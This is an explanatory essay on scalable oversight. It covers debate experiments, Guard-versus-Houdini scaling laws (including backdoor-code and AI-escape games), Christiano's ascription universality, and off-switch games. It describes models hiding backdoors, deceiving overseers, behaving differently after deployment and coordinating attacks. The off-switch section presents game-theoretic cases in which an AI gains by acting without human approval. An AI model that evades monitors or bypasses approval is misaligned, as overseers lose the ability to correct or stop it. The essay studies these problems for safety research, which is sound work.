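Debate between two AI systems is one way to help an overseer. An AI critic, better tools, more time or a vote among several judges may also let the overseer check things they couldn't check before. But the model they oversee is improving too, so the overseer may be able to check more every year and still fall further behind.

### Checking and doing

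In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argues that in many fields it is easier to evaluate work than to produce it. Football fans can see who is winning without being able to play well, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. The same seems true of academic research. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, usually takes more than 1,000 hours, while four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total. Yet review committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

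That figure is less impressive than it looks. If two committees each accepted a quarter of all papers at random, they would agree 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right.

Leike himself gives some exceptions to the claim that checking work is easier than doing it. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. He expects work designed to fool an evaluator to be harder to check than ordinary work. He is unsure about code that is too dangerous to run, because rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* adds that some parts of alignment research seem easier to evaluate than others.

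Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, pointed out that AI progress doesn't by itself let people evaluate harder tasks. He proposed building up in levels. People train an assistant on tasks they can check alone, then use it to check harder work, such as a large program with subtle bugs. If the assistant points to a line and an input that makes the program fail, a person can confirm the bug without searching for it. People can then train a better assistant on these harder tasks. The difficulty is knowing which level a task belongs to, and a model that follows the instrumental policy might be better at judging this than its overseers.

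Leike also described a way to measure whether an AI assistant helps evaluators find flaws. Researchers plant a flaw in a real answer, show evaluators either the original or the flawed version, and count how often the evaluators find the flaw with and without the assistant. In an experiment on summaries, people who had AI-written critiques found about 50% more flaws. An audience member warned that an assistant might learn to recognise signs of editing instead of the flaw.

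### Four oversight games

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight depends on the difference in ability between the two sides. They had 14 language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to catch or stop a "Houdini". They then used the results to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. If E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H the Houdini's, the Guard's chance of winning is

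p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its Houdini should therefore win 1/(1 + 10) of the time, or about 9%.

The researchers compared these ratings with a general one from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expected a model's rating in a game to stay flat until it was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and finally level off once it played perfectly. On the rising part,

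E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

where g is the model's general rating, g₁ is the general rating at which E begins to rise from its lowest value, E₁, and α is the number of points gained in the game for each point of general ability. A simple counting game followed this pattern fairly well.

| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated oversight success at a gap of 400 general points |
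|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Villagers try to identify the secret killer among them | Both roles improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge reads two debaters' arguments and picks the true answer | The judge improves; the debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer looks for a hidden fault in a program | The saboteur improves much faster than the reviewer | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to keep an AI from escaping in a simulated story | The monitor improves; the escaping AI barely does | 9.4% |

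The success rates differ partly because the games differ. A judge who guessed at random would win half of all debates, so 51.7% is only slightly better than chance. In Wargames, a more capable Houdini is barely more likely to escape, so the low success rate probably reflects how hard the monitor's job is, and might be almost as low if the monitor were as capable as Houdini.

The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377. To estimate success at a gap of 400, Engels and colleagues had to extend their lines beyond any pair of models they had tested. This matters most in Backdoor Code, where even the strongest saboteurs did not clearly succeed more than half the time against the weakest reviewers. More capable saboteurs produced more working backdoors, but these were no harder to spot. The data therefore don't show models getting better at hiding flaws, which was Leike's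 worry.

All these models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones are far more capable. The older models were also following instructions to deceive, and a model that learned to deceive in training might do it differently.

### Climbing in small steps

The success rates in the table assume that people can divide the gap into steps. In *nested oversight*, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and oversees the next. Engels and colleagues calculate the overall chance of success by multiplying the chances at each step, because a failure at any step makes the whole chain fail.

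Suppose the target model is 1,000 general points above the first overseer, and each extra general point adds one point to a model's rating in either role. Suppose also that the game favours Guards by 500 points when the two sides are equally capable. If people cover the gap in a single step, the Guard is 500 points behind in the game and has a 5% chance of success. If they take five steps of 200 points instead, each Guard is 300 points ahead and has an 85% chance. The chance that all five succeed is 0.85⁵, or about 44%.

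Small steps don't help if the game gives Guards no such advantage. Oversight then has about a 0.3% chance of success in one step and about a 0.08% chance in five. Each of the five steps is easier than the single large one, but the Guard will still probably lose any given step, and has to win all five. So nested oversight depends on finding tasks in which an overseer can beat an equally capable opponent, which is close to Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation.

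The calculation treats the steps as independent, but an overseer might approve a model with a subtle fault, and that model might then overlook the same fault in its successor. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that links between steps could make errors grow or shrink.

They also consider what happens if people have to repeat the whole process. If each round carries a 10% chance of permanent loss of control, the chance of avoiding it falls below half after seven rounds.

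### Judges who can't read the text

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people and AI models questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. Two AI debaters had the text and argued for different answers. In another version, called *consultancy*, a single AI adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

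People answered 60% of questions correctly without help, 78% with a single adviser and 88% after a debate. AI judges answered 48%, 54% and 76% correctly under the same conditions. Making the debaters more persuasive improved judges' accuracy, because the debater with the correct answer gained more than its opponent, but making the single adviser more persuasive reduced it.

The debaters could also quote the story, and a tool confirmed that each quotation was genuine. Part of debate's benefit may therefore have come from showing judges evidence they lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the adviser's side was random. But when no text was hidden from the judges, those who saw these debates didn't consistently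 do better than judges who answered alone, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

### People with an AI adviser

A weaker overseer should ideally do better with a model than either could do alone. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found this when people chatted with an unreliable assistant. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and suggested a simpler explanation for some of the gain. People may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. If so, they were contributing facts the model didn't have, and that contribution will shrink as models learn more.

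Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They got 55% right alone and 71% after chatting with it. The model alone got 75%, so they would have done better by accepting its answer every time.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before chatting with it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no clear benefit overall. In a separate study, people who researched the model's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

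One reason may be that a false argument can sound as good as a true one. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), when people weren't confident in their own answers, AI models were equally persuasive whether they argued for the right or the wrong answer. People who were confident in the right answer were harder to mislead, but 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. The truth also had a smaller advantage when an AI system argued than when a person did.

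### Critics that help some judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments* tested help on claims about science and technology that most people don't know much about. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. These are some of the results for people and for AI judges without any planted beliefs:

| Judge and type of help | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
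| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Groups of people, debate and a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one adviser | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The declines for Gemma, and for Claude Sonnet 4 with an adviser, were statistically significant, but Claude's decline after debates wasn't. People gained from debate, but they started below 50%, partly because the researchers had chosen about half of them for holding a relevant false belief. Voting worked better than discussion. When several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their verdicts, a correct minority switched to the majority's verdict more often than an incorrect one.

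In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a rule that predicts when a critic will help a weaker model judge a stronger one's answers. In five pairings, the stronger model answered coding or logic problems, another copy of it criticised the answer, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In three pairings, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, could solve only 12.5% of the logic problems alone, but a critic helped it judge answers to them. Further rounds of argument after the first criticism made no measurable difference.

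In the other two pairings, the critic didn't help. It was no better than the judge at recognising correct answers, and its presence made the judge less careful. In one pairing, the judge checked the answer for itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With a critic, the judge tended to summarise what the critic wrote instead of testing it. This rule is plausible, but it rests on only five pairings and needs more evidence.

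In every pairing, the stronger model scored higher on checking answers than on producing them. The models solved 60–74% of problems and judged 76–91% of answers correctly. These results seem to support Leike's claim, but checking is easier to score well on because there are only two possible verdicts. A model that could solve 60% of problems, knew which ones they were and guessed on the rest would judge 80% of answers correctly. The difference between checking and solving scores also did not predict which judges a critic would help.

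*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AI systems cooperate instead of competing, to reduce a disagreement to simpler claims that a weak judge can check. This could help judges who summarise arguments without testing them, if the systems choose the right claims.

### More reach, less control

The results so far mix *absolute reach*, which is what an overseer can check, with *relative reach*, which is how well the overseer can check a particular model. Better tools can increase absolute reach even while relative reach falls.

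Suppose a Guard has a game rating of 1,000 and the Houdini it oversees has 1,100, which gives the Guard a 36% chance of winning. A better assistant raises the Guard to 1,200, but by then developers have built a Houdini rated 1,400. The Guard's chance against the new Houdini is 24%, although it would now beat the old one 64% of the time.

The experiments show that absolute reach can grow. Debate let people answer questions about stories they hadn't read, and more capable Guards generally did better against the same opponents. The evidence on relative reach is less encouraging. Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight generally becomes less likely to succeed as the capability gap between overseer and model widens, and Recchia and colleagues expect people to have less and less to add to what a model knows. Neither finding shows that the gap has to widen, since developers could improve overseers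 faster than the models they oversee.

Leike's plan depends mainly on absolute reach. He concedes that AI-assisted checking won't scale indefinitely, but thinks it only has to work well enough to supervise a lot of alignment research. A developer could follow this plan by using a model that its overseers can still check and holding back a stronger one. If the developer deploys the stronger model anyway, the overseers' success with the weaker one is little evidence that they can catch the stronger model's mistakes.

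Some facts don't get harder to check as models improve. For example, the jeweller who examines the SmartVault's diamond has the same task no matter which model guards it, as long as the model can't interfere.

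## What each answer means for amplification

In iterated amplification, a person and several copies of the current model work as a team to train the next model. The process can continue only if the team keeps up with every new model it trains. Developers can make the team faster and larger by adding copies, but that may not be enough, because some reasoning might work well in practice and still be impossible for any team of people to follow.

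In *Towards formalizing universality* (2019), Christiano tried to define the property the team would need. He gave it the awkward name *ascription universality* partly to show that the definition was preliminary.

### Being better informed

The definition compares a question-answering system A, such as HCH or a debate, with a computation C, such as a trained network. To find out what A believes, we ask it. C may not answer questions, so we have to infer its beliefs from what it does. If a program prints 1 for the number 97, and would have printed 0 if 97 were not prime, we could say it knows that 97 is prime. There may be many reasonable interpretations of the same program, and A has to be at least as well informed as C under all of them.

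Christiano represents a set of beliefs as a function E that gives an expected value for any quantity X. If X is 1 when it rains and 0 when it doesn't, E[X] is the probability of rain. Beliefs E₁ *dominate* beliefs E₂, from the standpoint of a third set of beliefs E, if

E[X | Φ(E₁, E₂)] = E[E₁[X] | Φ(E₁, E₂)]

for every bounded quantity X and every simple property Φ. Here Φ is anything that E might learn about what the other two believe. In words, whatever E learns about E₁ and E₂, it still expects E₁ to be right on average.

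Suppose a farmer reads two weather forecasts one morning. Ana gives a 70% chance of rain and Ben gives 40%. If Ana dominates Ben from the farmer's standpoint, the farmer should ignore Ben and put the chance of rain at 70%. But suppose the farmer knows that it rains on only 60% of days with this pair of forecasts. The left side of the equation is then 0.6 and the right side is 0.7, so Ana doesn't dominate Ben, whose forecast contains useful information that hers leaves out.

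Ana can dominate Ben without being closer to the truth every day. If it rains on 70 of those 100 days, Ben's lower forecast is closer on the other 30. A model can make lucky guesses in the same way, and no overseer could rule that out.

Suppose a model designs a computer. The overseer puts the chance of a hidden backdoor at 1%, while the model's internal estimate is 90%. If learning the model's estimate would make us think a backdoor was much more likely than 1%, the overseer doesn't dominate the model. An overseer that dominated the model would already have taken into account whatever led the model to its estimate.

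The definition depends on whose standpoint E represents. A commenter pointed out that if the farmer thinks of a random number, Ana can't know it, so the equation fails for that number. Christiano agreed that his definition requires E₁ to know every fact that E knows, and said he would like to relax this requirement. The requirement also means that a company's engineers could regard an overseer as universal while users who know other things disagree. Christiano also never specified exactly which interpretations of a program count as reasonable.

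Ascription universality doesn't require the overseer to understand all of the model's computation. Christiano's example is linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Running it is much easier than working out the line by hand, but it probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks.

### Reasoning that HCH would have to follow

To see whether HCH might be universal, Christiano imagined programs that search for a rule *f* fitting questions with known answers, then apply *f* to new questions.

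In the easiest case, *f* makes a few deductions from general principles, such as "Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying". HCH can follow the same deductions and check that they give the right answers to the old questions. This is evidence that the principles are true, so HCH can use them to reach every conclusion *f* would reach about a new case.

It is harder if *f* simulates a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, but none of its variables is labeled "Alice". HCH needs a *bridging hypothesis* that connects arrangements of atoms to facts about people. It could look for one that explains facts it already has, such as where Alice was sitting. Christiano hoped this wouldn't be much harder than finding the physics, because a simulation that explains facts about people must already encode part of the connection.

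His most alien example predicts whether the stock market will rise today by filling in a table of numbers, A. Each row stands for some proposition X(i), which is 1 if true and 0 if false, and so does each column. Each entry stands for the probability that two of the propositions are both true:

A(i, j) = E[X(i)X(j)]

The program has some rules that the table must satisfy. For example, if X(i) is certainly true, A(i, j) must equal A(j, j), the probability of X(j) alone. Among the tables that satisfy these rules, the program chooses the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries. That table's corner entry, A(0, 0), is the program's forecast.

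Anyone can check the forecast at the end of the day, but HCH can't work out what else the table implies just from knowing that the forecasts are good. The rest of the table may contain other beliefs, perhaps that a particular bank is about to fail, and HCH doesn't know which row concerns the bank.

Christiano hoped that a careful reasoner could work out the right labels because they explain both why the table obeys its rules and why its forecasts come true. With the wrong labels, each would need its own explanation. He called this argument "pretty speculative". He didn't expect HCH to rely on a proof that the method works, since finding the proof could be much harder than finding the program, and a version that people could follow might be far longer.

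A method's past success may also not settle whether people should trust it. In a forum discussion, Christiano gave the example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose intuitions suggested many theorems. People who prove some of them may come to trust his intuition about the others, but the proofs fit equally well with his intuition being reliable everywhere or only where people can check. If general reliability seemed ten times as likely at the start, that ratio will be the same after a thousand proofs, which leaves a 9% chance that his intuition fails where people can't check.

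Responding to a similar worry, Christiano said that such a failure probably wouldn't be catastrophic unless the process was giving true answers to earn people's trust and exploit it later. To rule that out, an overseer has to know something about the process that its answers don't reveal.

He was more optimistic about programs that design other programs. If *f* has good reasons to expect its new design to work, an overseer who knows everything *f* knows has those reasons too.

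### If every important fact is accessible

If overseers could reach every fact that matters for safety, amplification would need enough steps to reach those facts and a model that honestly imitated the team's answers.

In a 2021 interview with AXRP host Filan, Christiano described how the steps might work. An AI system starts with some facts and repeatedly derives new ones. A person who has seen what it derived in the first nine steps is much better able to judge what it claims at the tenth. Training can therefore reward the system for reporting each new fact accurately, not just for its final action.

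Long chains require very reliable imitation. If the model copies the team correctly 99.9% of the time, and a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent replies, there is a 63% chance that at least one is wrong. The team can catch some errors by asking important questions in several ways, but copies of one model may repeat the same mistake. A model could also imitate the team faithfully in training and behave differently after deployment. The team can discover this if the model's intentions are among the accessible facts and someone thinks to ask about them.

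The people in the team could be unreliable too. Christiano expected that someone who had to read arbitrarily complex messages would respond badly to some of them. HCH could give each person only short, simple questions, but people can use some kinds of expertise only when they see a lot at once. A doctor might recognise a disease from a whole scan but not from descriptions of its parts. Restricting the questions makes HCH safer, but may prevent it from reaching facts that an ordinary expert could recognise.

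### If access is a matter of degree

If an overseer can check a little more with every extra hour or tool, there is no fixed limit to what amplification can oversee. But it still has to keep up with the models it trains, using no more time and money than developers will accept.

Christiano's aim was for an idealised version of HCH with a budget of *kn* to dominate one with a budget of *n*, for some constant *k* greater than 1. If *k* is 1.1, the overseer costs 10% more to run than the system it oversees, but if *k* is 100, it costs 100 times as much, which gives competitors who skip oversight a huge advantage. The cost also multiplies if overseers need overseers of their own. The third overseer would cost 1.33 times as much as the original system if *k* is 1.1, and a million times as much if *k* is 100. Nobody has shown that any constant *k* is enough.

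The idealised version also assumes perfect optimisation. In practice, the overseer would need help from the network it oversees, for instance by training alongside it, sharing its weights or inspecting its activations. Christiano thought none of the practical versions he listed would plausibly be universal without a further mechanism.

In a 2022 discussion, he sketched a system that follows this approach. A single network would have one output that proposes plans and another that helps people evaluate them. Both would learn from the same data, so the evaluator should improve along with the planner. His own research concerned the remaining gap, where the planner relies on knowledge that the evaluator doesn't use when answering questions. More computation might not close that gap, because the network already has the knowledge.

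Developers could test the overseer before each round of amplification and stop when it falls too far behind the system it oversees. But as with nested oversight, small steps help only if the overseer starts with an advantage. The overseer could also pass every test while falling behind on questions that nobody can check.

### If some facts never appear

If the person and the model copies working together never produce a fact, no later round of training can teach it to the model. Christiano calls this kind of limit an *obstruction*.

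A model trained directly on results could still learn the fact. For example, it might learn through trial and error to judge reliably which technologies will be valuable, without anyone being able to explain how. Developers would then have to choose between a weaker model whose reasoning they can follow and a stronger one whose reasoning they can't. If the missing facts also met Christiano's three conditions for danger, systems with harmful goals could use them to outcompete people.

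In 2020 Christiano thought it unlikely that amplification or debate could solve this problem on their own as models improved. He expected them to leave some important knowledge inaccessible, and saw a significant chance that the eventual solution would look completely different. But he considered amplification the best concrete strategy because it addresses other gaps between people and models, such as speed and experience. He also knew of no other approach that had made progress on inaccessible knowledge.

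### Writing the knowledge down

One proposal is to search for knowledge that people can use themselves. Christiano called his version *learning the prior*, and a simplified version is called *imitative generalisation*.

Suppose a developer has labelled photographs of dogs, and every husky is standing on snow. A network might learn that white pixels at the bottom of the picture mean "husky", and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. The rule "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the photographs equally well, but people would find it much more plausible.

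Imitative generalisation uses that judgement. It searches for the instructions *z* that maximise

log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

P(z) is how plausible people find the instructions before they see the data. The other term measures how strongly someone following the instructions would expect the correct label yᵢ for each photograph xᵢ. Suppose this term comes to −50 for both rules, but people give the wolf rule a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right and the pixel rule 1 in a billion. The totals are about −57 and −71, so the search selects the wolf rule. People then use it to label new photographs, including huskies on grass, and a model learns to imitate their labels.

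For an overseer, *z* might be a guide to defending computer networks, distilled from more data than anyone could read. People would use the guide to judge new cases, so they wouldn't have to hope that a model trained on easy questions will answer hard ones honestly.

The main objection is that people may not be able to use everything a model knows, however it is written down. People can easily describe a husky, but nobody knows how to put a network's knowledge of protein folding into words. The guide could instead be a network with notes explaining what each part does. People would then have to check the notes, because a part that detects snow might be labeled "husky".

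A critic also doubted that people could judge how plausible a long guide is, since they are bad at judging even fairly simple claims, and the claims in a guide may affect one another. Another participant replied that people might only need to judge whether each change makes the guide better or worse, and that amplification could help them do so. The guide would then depend partly on amplification, the method it was supposed to repair.

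Imitative generalisation is still closer to a research proposal than a working algorithm. A later overview, *notes on learning the prior*, treats Christiano's idea as an instructive exercise rather than a complete plan. A comment on the overview mentions that if something like eliciting latent knowledge works, a model could be restricted to acting only on the human-readable knowledge. Without this restriction, a model could give people a useful guide while basing its own actions on something else.

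### Evidence from inside the model

Overseers could also look for the missing facts in the model's internal workings. Christiano gave Filan the example of an AI system that builds a pleasant village in front of a camera while the world outside the camera's view is terrible. Like the SmartVault's predictor, the system has to keep track of what the camera doesn't show, so a tool that examined its computation might detect the deception.

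Christiano was also looking for ways to reward a model for giving consistent answers for the right reason. Suppose a model that reports barking usually also reports a dog. A human simulator could pass this consistency check too, because people expect a dog when they hear barking. Christiano hoped the honest model's consistency would have a simpler explanation, in an extreme case a single weight in the network, and that training could favour models with simple explanations. In 2021 he said none of the early versions of this idea quite worked.

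Researchers now have better tools for reading activations, such as natural language autoencoders, but an overseer still can't easily check what these tools suggest about a model's aims.

A critic raised a different problem in the 2022 discussion with Christiano. A model that takes notes and uses tools can do some of its reasoning outside its network. Christiano agreed in principle that this was possible even with pencil and paper. Such a system might deliberately take power from people even though its network never represents that plan. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, for example, developed their plans partly through messages to one another.

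### Asking for less

Developers could avoid some of these problems by giving AI systems only work that people can evaluate. How much this rules out depends on how long people wait before judging the work. Christiano imagined an AI system that writes emails for him. He could rate an email when he reads it, after his friend replies, or three years later, when he knows whether the friendship has lasted. A system that has sent a hundred billion emails may know much better than he does which email will get a good reply, so rating emails as soon as he reads them wastes some of that knowledge. Waiting makes an email easier to judge, but also gives the system more opportunity to manipulate the judgement.

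In 2021 Christiano thought it was very unclear how soon AI systems would need to do work that people couldn't evaluate. AI might transform the world before then. In mathematics, models already produce proofs faster than experts can review them.

Competition makes it hard to limit AI to work that people can evaluate. If delegating work to AI is much more efficient than any alternative, people who delegate less will fall behind. Christiano also expected some of AI's most valuable contributions to be in decisions that require something like wisdom, such as how society should manage risks from new technologies. People can't easily evaluate advice on those decisions, so this limit would exclude some of the help they most need.

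### Waiting for approval

A milder restriction lets an AI system propose anything but makes it wait for a person's approval. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this in 2017 with the *off-switch game*, in which an AI system can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. Both aim for the best outcome for the person, but only the person knows exactly what that is. If the person is rational and has all the information the system has, waiting never makes the outcome worse.

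*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when a person and an AI system each know something the other doesn't. In one example, the person asks the AI system to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI system knows whether its code is the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

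| Score if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI system always waits for approval, the person's best policy is to approve the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average score of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the system instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only for approval of modern code, the person again approves only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So an AI system may have a reason to bypass a perfectly rational overseer even when the two have exactly the same goals.

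If the AI system could tell the person which type of code it had written, the person could approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The system would then have no reason to act without approval. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI system can communicate everything it has observed, always waiting for approval is among the best policies. An ascription-universal overseer would be in a similar position, because it would already know whatever the AI system could tell it.

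Partial improvements can instead make the AI system wait less often. In another version of the game, the person sees only whether the operating system's version number begins with 1 or 2, and the AI system's best policy is always to wait. When the person can see the full number, the best average score rises from 1 to 1.33, but to achieve it the system has to run one type of code without asking. The extra information allows better coordination, which in this case involves less waiting. Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can have the same effect.

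These games are very simple: asking for approval carries no penalty, and both sides have the same goal. Garber and colleagues leave open how often similar situations arise in practice. By the games' scoring, people are better off when the AI system sometimes acts alone. But the scores may leave out things people care about, including the ability to stop the system. A developer worried about this could require approval every time, which would reduce the average score from 1.75 to 1 in the file-deletion example.
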